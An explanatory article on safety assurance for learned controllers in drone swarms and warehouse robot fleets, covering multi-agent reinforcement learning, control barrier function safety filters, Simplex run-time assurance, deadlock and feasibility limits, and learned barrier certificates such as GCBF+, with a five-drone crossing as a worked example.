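# Safety assurance for learned controllers in drone swarms and robot fleets

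## What are learned controllers for swarms and fleets, and what does assuring them involve?

A learned controller, or policy, is a function that turns what a robot senses into its next action. It is usually a neural network, and it learns its behaviour from data or simulated trial and error, whereas older controllers follow rules written by engineers. Researchers have flown small teams of drones with learned controllers, and Amazon is exploring learned models of robot traffic on its warehouse floors. Safety assurance means giving people sound reasons to trust such machines around each other and the public. *AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023), a proposed assurance process for robot swarms, uses the definition from the international standards body ISO, which describes assurance as planned, systematic activity that provides "adequate confidence" that something will meet its requirements.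 For a team of robots, that confidence usually rests on a mix of proof, measurement and assumption.

The running example is five drones that have to cross the same patch of air at the same height, each starting from a different side.

### Swarms, fleets and where decisions happen

A swarm is a group of many robots that coordinate mainly by acting on local information, meaning what each one senses and perhaps what its neighbours transmit. A fleet is a group of many robots under one operator, often with central scheduling and often with the same software. A fleet can also behave as a swarm.

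Where the decisions happen matters more for safety. Under central scheduling, one computer collects information from every robot and assigns tasks and routes; it could give each of the five drones its own time slot for the crossing. Under decentralised execution, each drone chooses its own actions from its own observations and has to watch for the other four. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems*, use "decentralised" only for robots that do not communicate and "distributed" for those that do, but they acknowledge that the literature uses the two words interchangeably.

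Central planners already route hundreds of robots in warehouses. Zhou and Hunt (2026), in *Facultative Swarming*, write that these planners coordinate robots efficiently and that engineers can verify them, but that they are brittle when radio channels saturate or drop out. Pure swarms cope better with these conditions but lack the overall efficiency and formal checkability that industrial certifiers want. Zhou and Hunt propose a hybrid in which a central planner runs the group in good conditions, and robots in a congested sector or beyond radio range switch to local rules until they can rejoin. An assessor of such a hybrid has to examine both modes and the switch between them.

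### How the controllers learn

In reinforcement learning, a robot (usually a simulated one at first) tries actions and receives a numerical reward for the results. The designer of the crossing task might give points for reaching the far side and take points away for a collision. The training algorithm then adjusts the network to favour actions that lead to higher totals. The designer does not specify the avoidance manoeuvre, and the penalty discourages collisions without ruling them out.

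Teams complicate this because each robot's policy is part of the others' environment, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. When one drone learns to swerve left, what the others had learned about it becomes outdated. The usual response is centralised training with decentralised execution, which Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, calls the most common approach, though to his knowledge no one has formally defined it. Training typically takes place in a simulator, where the algorithm can use any information available, including every robot's observations and the true state of the world. During execution, each robot acts only on its own history of observations.

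One widespread version trains two kinds of network. A critic receives the whole team's information and estimates how well the team will do from that point on. Each robot also has an actor, which receives only local information and chooses the robot's actions. The critic's estimates guide the changes to the actors during training, and developers stop using the critic once training ends.

Amato contrasts this with two alternatives. The first keeps central control during operation as well as training, which lets every action depend on every robot's information but needs fast, reliable communication and scales badly. The second has each robot learn separately from the start, which is simple but gives up the shared information that helps a team learn to coordinate.

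This matters for assurance because information that kept the team safe in training may be missing in flight. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026), the researchers trained a policy alongside a central safety filter, which changes a controller's proposed action as little as possible to meet a safety constraint. They then removed the filter and flew the policies, trained for three drones, on teams of three and five small quadrotors. The control was decentralised only in that each drone's decisions were based on restricted information. A motion-capture system supplied the positions, and a ground computer built each drone's observation and ran the policy, so the experiment did not test whether the drones could gather that information for themselves.

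*Decentralized End-to-End Multi-AAV Pursuit Using Predictive Spatio-Temporal Observation via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) went further in this respect. Its drones chased a target outdoors using their own laser scanners and computers, and took about 4 milliseconds of each 100-millisecond control cycle to process an observation and choose an action. However, the target's position came from estimates that the aircraft shared, in place of an onboard detection system.

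### Where the learning sits

A robot's software usually has several layers. Perception estimates where the robot is and what surrounds it, planning computes a path, and low-level control turns the path into motor commands. A fleet may add a scheduler as another layer. Any of these layers can include learned parts, so two robots that both "use AI" may have almost no learned parts in common.

*The Unified Autonomy Stack* (Dharmadhikari, Khedekar and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source system for flying and legged robots with a typical mixture of learned and conventional components. The system finds paths by sampling-based search over a map, without a learned policy. It uses a vision-language model to recognise objects and a learned policy to steer around obstacles missing from the map. Below that policy is a last-resort filter based on a barrier function, a function of the robot's state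 that is non-negative inside a chosen safe set. Standard controllers, such as a drone autopilot, carry out the resulting commands.

*VLN on the Fly* (2026) instead puts a learned policy at the lowest level of control. A model interprets a spoken-style instruction, a geometric planner sets target positions, and a trained network flies the aircraft to them. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) reviews the far extreme, end-to-end controllers in which one network does nearly everything, mapping raw sensor data straight to flight commands. *VLN on the Fly* argues for separate stages because a single network gives up both the interfaces that engineers can inspect and the safety guards of a conventional path planner. This argument matters for assurance because engineers can add a check at each inspectable interface.

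*Network Distributed Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Consensus Control of Quadcopters* (2026) describes a learned planner that sets target positions for a team of drones, while a separate controller tracks those positions. The researchers trained the planner on three drones and ran it with up to 250, each observing two neighbours. The teams still converged, though the largest ones ended up more spread out.

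Learned models for fleet traffic are often used for prediction. *DeepFleet* (2025), from Amazon Robotics, presents models trained on the movements of hundreds of thousands of warehouse robots, which take their tasks from a central coordinator. The models forecast where robots will go and how much they will delay one another, and the best of them estimated congestion delay to within 3.4%. The company hopes to use them for routing, but its published tests measure only their forecasts. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Müller (2025) let learned policies choose robots' moves in simulated warehouses. The policies beat hand-written rules in complex, congested layouts, but the rules stayed competitive in layouts with plenty of room because they need less computing.

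Many systems called swarms involve little or no learning. *Drone Swarm Technologies* (2023), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, counts any technology that coordinates three or more drones with limited human attention, even if every flight path is fixed in advance. Drone light shows are a familiar example. According to Skybrush, which makes software for these shows, each drone follows its own pre-programmed trajectory, timed by a shared satellite clock, and does not communicate with the others. The design software plans the spacing between drones beforehand, and operators keep independent radio links for emergencies. TempestDroneworx, a contractor reporting to the US Federal Aviation Administration, likewise describes swarms of identical, pre-programmed drones as a common way to fly several at once. A good safety record for such shows is evidence about pre-planned flight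 paths and satellite positioning, but provides very little evidence about learned control.

### The hazards

The same handful of dangers recurs across drones and ground robots:

- **Collision** with another robot, an obstacle or a person. *AERoS* works through a robot cloakroom for public events, and one of its example requirements keeps each robot below 0.25 metres per second within 3 metres of an attendee.
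- **Leaving the permitted area**, for instance when a drone drifts over a crowd or a ground robot rolls into an aisle reserved for people.
- **Deadlock**, in which robots block one another and none can proceed. On a warehouse floor this costs time. Drones that hover in a deadlock are also draining their batteries.
- **Lost or late communication**, which leaves robots acting on old information or none. In the cloakroom example, a total communication failure in 10% of the robots may raise the number of high-impact collisions over a day by less than 0.1%.
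- **One fault repeated across identical robots.** If all five drones run the same network, a situation that fools one can fool them all, perhaps at the same moment. Spare robots protect a team against random breakdowns but give much less protection against a shared mistake.

These hazards compound one another. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe how one robot's failure can spread to its neighbours and eventually endanger the whole swarm, and they warn that the real sequence is hard to separate into distinct causes and events.

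### What assurance has to show

Engineers divide the demands on a controller into safety and liveness. Safety means that nothing bad ever happens. Garg and colleagues formalize this as a requirement that a team starting in a safe set of states never leaves it. For collisions between robots, the safe set contains every arrangement in which |pᵢ − pⱼ| > r for each pair of robots i and j, where pᵢ is the position of robot i and r is the smallest acceptable distance. Liveness means that the task eventually gets done, for example that every drone reaches its destination. A controller that keeps every drone on the ground is safe but doesn't satisfy liveness.

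Verification and validation can involve similar tests, but they have different purposes. In NASA's systems engineering handbook, verification shows that a product complies with each written requirement, while validation shows that it achieves its purpose in the intended environment. For the crossing, verification could establish that the drones always stay one metre apart. Validation would check whether one metre is enough in a gusty wind, and whether the requirements cover people standing underneath.

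Certification is a formal decision by an authority or an accredited body that a system meets a stated set of requirements. The evidence may take the form of a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The requirements for swarms are incomplete. The ISO standards for industrial and service robots that Abeywickrama and colleagues reviewed cover individual robots but omit safety problems that arise only at the level of the swarm.

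### Why a team is harder to assure than a classifier or a single robot

Unlike an image classifier's output, a learned controller's actions affect its later inputs, so one mistake can lead to others. A drone that steers slightly wrong arrives somewhere slightly different and chooses its next action from there, possibly in a situation that its training never covered. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) stress in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that a policy can withstand small disturbances at every step and still become unsafe as errors compound over a long run. High accuracy on a fixed set of test inputs therefore doesn't show that a flight will be safe.

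A single robot has that difficulty too. In a team, each robot also sees only part of the scene, and the part it can't see includes other robots making their own decisions. One of the five drones may be hidden behind another, so a drone can respond correctly to everything in view and still collide.

Partial views also make good joint behaviour hard to find, because each robot must choose an action for every history of observations it might have. Real sensors and motors offer many options, but even with only two possible observations, two actions and three decisions, each robot has 2⁷ = 128 possible policies by Amato's formula. Five such robots have 128⁵, or about 34 billion, joint policies.

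Collisions also become more likely as the team grows. A group of n robots contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might collide, which makes 10 pairs for five drones and 190 for twenty. As an illustration, if each pair had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of colliding during a crossing, the chance of at least one collision would be about 1% with five drones and 17% with twenty. Real encounters are not independent, but measured results show a similar trend. Garg and colleagues describe learned navigation policies that had no safety violations in small teams but had violation rates above 3% with eight robots in one study and with twenty in another. For one of these methods, the deadlock rate also rose to 1.6% with ten robots.

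The number of pairs of robots grows with the square of the team's size, but the number of joint states, or possible conditions of the whole team at one moment, grows exponentially. A drone's position and velocity take six numbers to describe. If a checking program splits the range of each number into ten bands, one drone has a million possible states, five drones have 10³⁰ and twenty have 10¹²⁰. No program can check every state of the larger teams one by one, and tests can sample only a tiny fraction of them. The team may also change during operation as robots join, leave or lose contact, so a result for one pattern of links between robots may not hold for the next.

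The last difficulty is emergent behaviour, a group pattern that comes from interactions between robots and appears in no single robot's rules. *DeepFleet* names congestion, deadlocks and traffic waves as examples from warehouse floors. The five drones can also deadlock if each has learned to stop and give way whenever another drone comes close. Each behaves well when tested alone against an obstacle or a single passing aircraft, but if all five reach the middle together, each waits for the others and none moves. Marzari and colleagues say it is an open question when checking each robot separately is enough to guarantee the team's safety.

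## How does a safety filter stop a learned controller from causing a collision?

A safety filter sits between a learned controller and the robot's motors. It checks each proposed action and changes it only as much as safety requires. The check uses the robots' positions and a model of how they move, but nothing from inside the neural network, so engineers can retrain or replace the network without redoing the safety analysis. Filters for robot teams commonly use a constraint built from a barrier function.

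### The barrier condition

Take two of the drones from the crossing, at positions p₁ and p₂, and suppose that they must stay at least a distance D apart. The barrier function is the spare distance between them:

h = |p₁ − p₂| − D

The value of h is positive while the drones have room to spare, zero at the limit and negative when they are too close. A rule that only reacted once h reached zero would come too late, because the drones could arrive at the limit at full speed. The filter therefore restricts how fast h may shrink, and the restriction tightens as h gets smaller:

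dh/dt + αh ≥ 0

Here dh/dt is the rate at which the spare distance changes, and α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. The condition means that the drones can approach each other at a speed of at most αh.

The condition keeps the pair safe even if the drones always close as fast as it permits. In that case dh/dt = −αh, whose solution, h(t) = h(0)e^(−αt), shrinks towards zero without reaching it. If the drones close more slowly, h stays larger. A pair that starts with h at or above zero therefore keeps it there as long as the condition holds. Control theorists call a set of states forward invariant if a system that starts in the set stays in it.

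If the drones accept velocity commands u₁ and u₂, then dh/dt = n·(u₁ − u₂), where n is the unit vector pointing from drone 2 to drone 1. This rate depends only on motion along the line between the drones, so the condition doesn't restrict sideways motion.

The argument above treats time as continuous, but computers issue commands in steps. The guarantee still holds for velocity-controlled robots. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* proves that the spare distance h loses at most a fraction αΔt of its value in a step of length Δt, provided αΔt is at most 1. With α = 1 per second and a 50-millisecond step, h can shrink by at most 5% per step.

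### The smallest correction

A team has one barrier condition for every pair of robots. If ûᵢ is the velocity that the learned controller proposes for robot i, the filter solves this problem at every step:

minimise Σ |uᵢ − ûᵢ|²

subject to nᵢⱼ·(uᵢ − uⱼ) + αhᵢⱼ ≥ 0 for every pair i, j, with every uᵢ inside the robot's speed limits

The filter solves a quadratic program, which means it minimises a sum of squares subject to linear constraints. Standard solvers do this quickly. If the proposed velocities already meet every constraint, the filter leaves them unchanged.

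Now suppose the two drones fly straight at each other. They are 1.5 m apart and the required separation is 0.5 m, so h = 1 m. With α = 1 per second, the permitted closing speed is 1 m/s. Each controller proposes an approach at 1 m/s, for a closing speed of 2 m/s, so the filter must remove 1 m/s in total. It minimizes the sum of the squared speed changes, which is 1 if one drone takes the whole cut and 0.5 if they split it equally, so it slows both drones to 0.5 m/s.

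The speed limit keeps falling as the drones approach each other. When they are 1 m apart, each may fly at up to 0.25 m/s, and at 0.6 m the limit is only 0.05 m/s.

α determines how early the filter steps in. A larger α interferes less with the task but leaves less room for error. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* used α = 3 per second for its velocity-controlled robots. With that value, the two drones could keep closing at 2 m/s until they were about 1.17 m apart.

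### Robots that need room to brake

The head-on example assumes that a drone can change its velocity instantly. Real drones and ground robots have to accelerate and brake, so the safe distance depends on speed. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the states that satisfy a constraint now from the smaller set of states from which the robot can keep satisfying it. The paper's example is a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not yet hit the wall but can no longer avoid it.

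Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, built the braking distance into the barrier. If two robots can brake at a₁ and a₂ and are a distance d apart, their closing speed v has to satisfy

v ≤ √(2(a₁ + a₂)(d − D))

The barrier function is the right-hand side minus the left, and the filter now corrects accelerations. If each drone in the head-on case can brake at 1 m/s², they need 1 m to stop from a closing speed of 2 m/s, which is all the spare distance they have. At 0.5 m/s² each, they would need 2 m and would break the separation limit whatever the filter did.

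A more general method applies the barrier condition twice. The designer defines ψ = dh/dt + α₁h and then requires dψ/dt + α₂ψ ≥ 0, which brings acceleration into the constraint. This works for many kinds of robot, but the quadratic program may no longer have a solution. A velocity-controlled robot in the safe set can always satisfy its conditions by standing still, but a robot that commands acceleration can coast into a state where no acceleration within its limits is enough. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* uses a filter that can violate such constraints at a heavy penalty, so it always returns an answer. The paper reports no collisions in training with these robots, but it claims no proof for them like the one for velocity control.

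### Early use on robot teams

Wang and colleagues extended earlier barrier filters, in which all robots did an equal share of the work of avoiding collisions, to teams of robots that differ in agility. They gave the more agile robots a larger share. They also proved that a robot doesn't need to know how hard its neighbours can brake, as long as it starts with a low guess and raises it only as it observes stronger acceleration.

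The hardware test used three small Khepera robots and one Magellan Pro, which was about three times as wide and had a quarter of their acceleration. The robots swapped places across a rectangle under controllers that ignored collisions. The filter steered the small robots aside while the large one, which could not brake quickly, kept going. One run with four robots shows that the method works on real machines but does not give a failure rate.

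The Robotarium, a laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology where outside researchers and students upload code to run on real robots, put the same idea into regular use. *Safe, Remote-Access Swarm Robotics Research on the Robotarium* (Pickem, Wang and colleagues, 2016) describes up to 20 small wheeled robots with a barrier filter that corrects the users' commands about 20 times a second. The designers wanted the laboratory to run around the clock, and pointed out that even a small chance of collision becomes a near certainty over enough time.

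The filter treats uploaded code as an unknown source of commands, just as it would treat a neural network. However, users could switch the filter off if their code earned a high safety score in simulation, based on how often and how hard the simulated robots hit things. When the filter was off, the evidence for safety came from simulation instead of the barrier proof.

### Simplex, shielding and run-time assurance

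Barrier filters are one kind of run-time assurance, in which a trusted mechanism can override an untrusted controller. The untrusted controller can be a person. Hobbs and colleagues describe an F-16 student pilot who passed out in a hard turn over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in under ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

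Engineers first proposed the Simplex architecture, an older form of run-time assurance, as a way to test new controllers on safety-critical machines and update them during operation. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) lists its three parts: a high-performance controller without a safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Unlike a barrier filter, which adjusts the proposed action, a Simplex monitor replaces it altogether.

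The monitor has to switch to the backup controller while the backup can still prevent a collision. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) gives the example of a ground rover whose backup brakes as hard as it can. The rover needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop from speed v with maximum deceleration a. At 2 m/s and 2 m/s², that is 1 m, so the monitor must switch while the nearest obstacle is still farther away than 1 m plus the distance the rover could cover before the next check.

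In a team, the backup also has to allow for what the other robots do. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) gives every robot its own monitor and backup, both based on barrier functions. Each monitor calculates how far the barrier function's value, h, could fall in one control step if the robots took the worst possible actions, and it switches to the backup when h is smaller than that amount. It returns control to the learned controller only when h exceeds several times that amount, which prevents rapid switching between the two. The robot's task is on hold while the backup runs, because the backup is designed only for safety.

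Proving in advance that a backup controller is safe can be difficult. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replaced that proof with checks during operation, which let them use controllers that work well but are hard to analyze. In one case study, their method provably prevented collisions within groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks, even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

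"Shielding" is a looser term. According to Hobbs and colleagues, reinforcement learning researchers often use "shield" for a run-time assurance mechanism that operates during training. Garg and colleagues apply "shielding" to any method that hands safety to a separate filter, including barrier functions, filters that plan ahead and rule-based machines that block forbidden actions. Of the four families of methods they compare for safe multi-robot learning, they credit only shielding with guarantees in both theory and practice. They also say it requires, among other things, a known model of the robots' motion.

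Hobbs and colleagues caution that run-time assurance should add to confidence in the main controller, not replace it. This matters when the assumptions behind the filter fail.

### When no action meets every constraint

The barrier proof assumes that at every step some available action satisfies all the conditions. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) points out that when several safety requirements are combined with actuator limits, the quadratic program may have a solution in only some states. Wang and colleagues had already acknowledged this problem for crowded robots.

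There are two situations in which no available action satisfies all of a drone's collision constraints, and *Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (2026) counts them separately. The drone may be approaching a neighbour too fast for its motors to satisfy even the constraint for that neighbour, or it may be caught between two neighbours, able to accelerate away from either but not both. The paper's filter then chooses the action with the smallest weighted violation. The drone still receives a sensible command, but the safety guarantee no longer applies.

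Sah and Keshavan (2026), in *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters*, measured how often a safety filter has no solution in deliberately dense traffic. They simulated 6 to 12 vehicles crossing a 5.2-metre square to random goals, where each vehicle could accelerate only along its heading. Even a central filter with information about every vehicle had no solution at 6.8% of control steps for identical vehicles and 5.6% for mixed ones. A team with more space should meet this problem less often.

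Retuning the filter helps only to a limited extent. Sah and Keshavan prove that, for the usual form of these constraints, changing constants such as α changes what the constraints require but not what the motors can do. For vehicles with restricted movement, even stronger motors would not help in some arrangements. Sah and Keshavan's method can identify which pair of vehicles is causing the conflict. In 94% of 52 conflicts, relaxing the constraint on the pair it picked out made the program solvable. Relaxing the constraint on the closest pair rarely worked.

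Another response is to allow small violations and enlarge the safety margin to absorb them. Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026) do this in *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* by calculating an upper limit on the violation. Tuning cannot remove the part of the violation caused by the robots' limited braking, so the robots have to keep further apart than originally required.

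### Wrong models and wrong positions

A safety filter enforces its condition using the model and measurements it receives. Hobbs and colleagues state that a guarantee derived from a model becomes invalid when the real system departs significantly from that model. For example, if a gust pushes a drone sideways at 0.3 m/s, the equation for dh/dt does not include that added velocity.

If a disturbance pushes h below zero, the condition requires dh/dt to be at least −αh, which is now positive, so the filter makes the robots move apart. This works only if they have not already touched. A more systematic remedy is to model a range of possible disturbances and require the filter to satisfy the condition for the worst of them. This needs a credible limit on the disturbance, and a larger limit makes the robots stay farther apart.

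Position errors reduce the safety margin. If each drone's position estimate can be wrong by 0.1 m, two drones that appear to be 0.5 m apart may really be 0.3 m apart. The designer would have to raise the required separation to 0.7 m to guarantee an actual separation of 0.5 m. Delay also reduces the margin, because at a closing speed of 1 m/s, a measurement that is 100 milliseconds old overstates the distance by 0.1 m.

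Most of the evidence so far comes from settings that avoid this difficulty. Wang and colleagues used motion capture, and the Robotarium tracked its robots with an overhead camera. The flocking case in the distributed Simplex work assumes that each robot accurately senses its neighbours' positions and velocities. A filter also has no constraint for an obstacle that the sensors miss altogether, so it does not protect a person they fail to detect.

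### Safe but stuck

The quadratic program follows the task as closely as the safety constraint allows. In the head-on case, both drones slow down as the distance between them approaches 0.5 m. After three seconds, each is moving at about 0.025 m/s. Nothing in the program makes either drone turn aside, so they avoid a collision but never get past each other.

Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022), in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, proved that two robots using a common type of barrier filter always deadlock if they start on the same line and each has its goal beyond the other's starting point, even if one controller is more aggressive than the other. The deadlocked states lie on the boundary of the safe set, where each robot's push towards its goal balances the filter's push away from its neighbours. The number of possible deadlock arrangements grows combinatorially with team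 size. When Grover and colleagues ran the filter on three real Khepera robots, the robots stopped short of their goals and someone had to free them by hand.

Exact symmetry is rare outside a laboratory, and a small disturbance can push robots out of deadlock, but Grover and colleagues note that nothing guarantees they will stay out. They designed a decentralised procedure that provably gets robots out of deadlock and on to their goals, and demonstrated it with two and three robots. Rostomyan and colleagues instead prevent deadlock with a central controller that includes preferences about which robot should yield, so one slows before the safety constraint forces both to stop. They derive conditions that rule out deadlock for any number of robots, but they test the controller only in simulation. Their robots also move along fixed straight corridors through a single shared zone, while five drones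 in open air have many more ways to block one another.

### The cost of a central filter, and what decentralised filters give up

The joint quadratic program needs every robot's state and proposed action. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* reports a median solving time, on a single processor thread, of 0.3 milliseconds for three robots and 16.9 milliseconds for twenty. The control period was 50 milliseconds.

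Computing takes a third of the control period, so for teams of this size computing time alone does not rule out a central filter. But the measurement leaves out the time to gather the robots' states. Every robot also has to stay in contact with the computer that solves the program, so a radio failure could leave the whole team without its filter.

The filter can leave out some constraints because distant robots cannot threaten each other immediately. If no drone in the head-on example can exceed 1 m/s, two drones can never approach each other faster than 2 m/s, and the condition cannot restrict them until they are within 2.5 m. Wang and colleagues prove a similar result for robots that have to brake, so each robot needs constraints only for its neighbours.

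Decentralised filters split each pair's condition in two. In the simplest version, drone 1 must satisfy n·u₁ ≥ −½αh and drone 2 must satisfy −n·u₂ ≥ −½αh. Adding the two inequalities gives the original condition, so the pair is safe if both drones comply. Each drone solves its own small optimisation problem and does not need to know what the other will do.

The equal split is less flexible than the joint filter. If drone 2 is hovering, the joint filter would let drone 1 approach at the full 1 m/s, because the closing speed is within the limit. Under the equal split, drone 1 may fly at only 0.5 m/s, because the other half of the allowance is reserved for drone 2 even when it is hovering.

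This rigidity can also make the filter fail in crowded conditions. In Sah and Keshavan's simulations, the filter found no solution at about 50% of control steps under the equal split, compared with 6 to 7% for the central filter. With identical vehicles, the failure rate rose from 27% for six vehicles to 69% for twelve. With mixed vehicles, 118 of 160 runs also broke the separation limit.

Sah and Keshavan then calculated the best split at each step, giving more of the burden to vehicles with room to manoeuvre. This was a large improvement, cutting the failures to about 6% of steps, but 24 of the 160 runs (15%) still broke the limit. The method also brings back much of what decentralisation was meant to avoid, because the system must use the joint state of all the vehicles to calculate the split and then send each vehicle its share.

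### Neighbours that do not cooperate

Every split of the constraint assumes that the other robot obeys its share. The safety proof by Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues applies only if all the robots run their architecture. Wang and colleagues allow neighbours with unknown braking limits and different settings, but those neighbours must still obey their share. A bird, a stranger's drone or a team member with a failed filter will not meet this assumption.

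In the head-on example, the protection fails if drone 2 flies on at 1 m/s without a filter. Drone 1 slows down as its half of the condition requires, but that half does not make it back away while h is positive. Once the distance has fallen to 0.3 m, well below the minimum, the condition requires drone 1 to retreat at only 0.1 m/s, and drone 2 soon hits it.

Drone 1 could instead take responsibility for the whole condition. It would then have to stop approaching at 1.5 m, retreat at 0.5 m/s by the time the distance was 1 m, and match the intruder's full 1 m/s at 0.5 m. This would keep the pair apart if drone 1 can measure the intruder's velocity, can fly backwards as fast as the intruder advances, and has clear air behind it, which it may not have in the middle of a five-drone crossing.

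## Can collision avoidance be trained into the controller itself?

A safety filter corrects a controller that may have learned nothing about avoiding collisions. The alternative is to train the controller to act safely on its own. Each robot would then need only its sensors and its neural network, without having to solve a joint optimization problem or maintain a radio link. Researchers have trained policies that rarely collide and have proved theorems about them, but the theorems depend on conditions that training encourages but does not guarantee.

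### Why a collision penalty is not enough

The simplest method, used in the crossing task, is to subtract points for a collision. Training favours the behaviour with the highest average score, which may include some collisions. Suppose a shortcut through the middle saves a drone 1 point and a collision loses it 100. Under the best possible policy, the drone takes the shortcut whenever the chance of a collision is below 1%. More training doesn't help, because the shortcut scores better on average.

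Published scoring schemes can also rank an unsafe robot above a safe one. *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gave simulated robots +10 for reaching a goal and −1 for each dangerous state they entered. A robot that entered nine dangerous states before reaching its goal would score +1, while one that waited safely and never arrived would score 0.

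A heavier collision penalty tends to make robots too cautious. *GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) varied the penalty in InforMARL, a leading reinforcement learning method for robot teams. InforMARL did well with penalty weights between 1 and 10. With lower weights, the robots sacrificed safety to reach their goals, and with higher ones, they often failed to reach them. The researchers also had to choose different weights for different simulated robots and scenes.

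Limiting the average constraint violation isn't sufficient either, as Zhang, So and colleagues (2025) explain in *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control*. A safety margin in one state can offset a violation in another, so the average can meet its limit while some robots still collide. Guaranteeing safety requires a condition that holds in every state the robots can reach, which a barrier function provides.

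### Learning the barrier function

In the head-on example, h was the spare distance between two drones. A function that always leaves enough room to brake is much harder to write down for a drone with limited thrust and complicated dynamics. Researchers therefore began training a neural network to represent h, alongside the policy it constrains.

Qin and colleagues did this for robot teams. Each robot has a policy network and a barrier network, and both receive the robot's own state and the states of its neighbours. Training pushes the two networks towards three conditions:

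- h is non-negative in every starting state.
- h is negative in every dangerous state.
- The policy satisfies the barrier condition, dh/dt + αh ≥ 0, wherever h is non-negative.

If every robot meets these conditions, the whole team is safe without a central coordinator. The researchers describe the conditions as a contract among the robots.

The number of neighbours changes during a run, so a network with a fixed number of inputs is unsuitable. Qin and colleagues' network encodes each neighbour separately, then keeps only the largest value of each feature across all neighbours, so the result has the same length however many neighbours there are. This let them train with 8 robots and test with up to 1,024. For the ground robots, they enlarged the arena along with the team to keep the crowding similar.

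The trained robots were still not completely safe. Qin and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to generalisation error, meaning that the networks may meet the conditions on every training sample but break them in a new state. The paper's statistical bound for unseen data covers only data drawn from the training distribution, and a deployed policy can steer the robots into different situations. To reduce this mismatch, Qin and colleagues repeatedly ran the latest policy and trained on the states it reached.

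*Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control* (Zhang, Garg and Fan, 2023) addressed another weakness of the 2021 network, which did not distinguish fellow robots that would help avoid a collision from obstacles that wouldn't. A robot is too cautious if it treats everything as an obstacle, and it may hit an obstacle if it expects the obstacle to move aside. The new version labelled robots and obstacles differently. It also used a simple goal-seeking controller to steer each robot until the learned barrier function indicated danger, at which point the learned policy took over. The safety theorem applied to a team of a given size, although the researchers trained with 16 robots and tested with more than 1,000.

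### GCBF+ and teams of any size

GCBF+ extended the theorem to teams of any size and replaced the switch with a single policy for both safety and progress. GCBF stands for "graph control barrier function". The graph has a node for each robot and for each point where a robot's laser scanner detects an obstacle. Each robot has an incoming link from every node within its sensing radius, which carries information such as relative position and velocity. Each robot is also linked to its goal.

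To calculate h for one robot, a small network first encodes each link. A second network gives each link an attention weight between 0 and 1 that represents how much that neighbour matters. The weights add up to 1. A final network then turns the weighted sum of the encoded links into h. The policy network has the same structure but produces an action.

The barrier loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, has three parts for each robot. Here γ is a small safety margin, set to 0.02, and [x]⁺ means x if x is positive and zero otherwise:

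- **Barrier condition:** [γ − dh/dt − αh]⁺ penalises an action that lets h fall too fast.
- **Safe states:** [γ − h]⁺ penalises a low value of h in a state labelled safe.
- **Unsafe states:** [γ + h]⁺ penalises a high value of h in a state labelled unsafe.

For example, if h = 0.05 in a safe state, the second part is zero. If the network assigns the same value to a collision state, the third part is 0.07, and training pushes h down.

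A robot that hasn't yet hit anything may already be unable to stop in time, so GCBF+ labels states by simulating the current policy forward, usually for 32 steps. It labels a state safe if the robot stays clear throughout, and unsafe if the robot is already in a collision. It leaves the remaining states unlabeled. The trained policy's safety rate dropped when the simulation ran for only 4 steps.

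A separate loss trains the policy to make progress toward its goal. At each training state, a central quadratic program finds the safe action closest to what a simple goal-seeking controller would do, and the policy learns to imitate that action. The program is used only during training. Earlier methods had the policy imitate the goal-seeking controller directly, so progress conflicted with safety whenever that controller headed for a collision.

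The theorem relies on each robot's h depending only on its surroundings. Adding robots beyond a robot's sensing radius doesn't change its barrier condition, and only a limited number can fit within that radius without colliding. If every robot's condition holds, every h stays non-negative and no robots collide, whether the team has 8 robots or 1,000.

The proof is harder because neighbours enter and leave sensing range. If h jumped when a robot crossed the edge of the sensing radius, it could drop below zero even though the condition on its rate of change had held until then. The definition therefore requires a neighbour at the edge to have no effect on h or its slope. Zhang and colleagues found that the attention weights in their trained networks approached zero at the edge, although no term in the loss explicitly required this.

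GCBF+ was trained with 8 robots and tested with up to 1,024. One set of tests kept the area fixed, so the largest teams were more than a hundred times as crowded as the smallest. With more than 1,000 robots, over 80% avoided every collision. This was strong compared with the competing methods, but at 80%, about 200 of 1,024 robots would still collide with something. In roomier arenas with 128 obstacles, more than 98% of the robots reached their goals without a collision, in teams of both 256 and 1,024.

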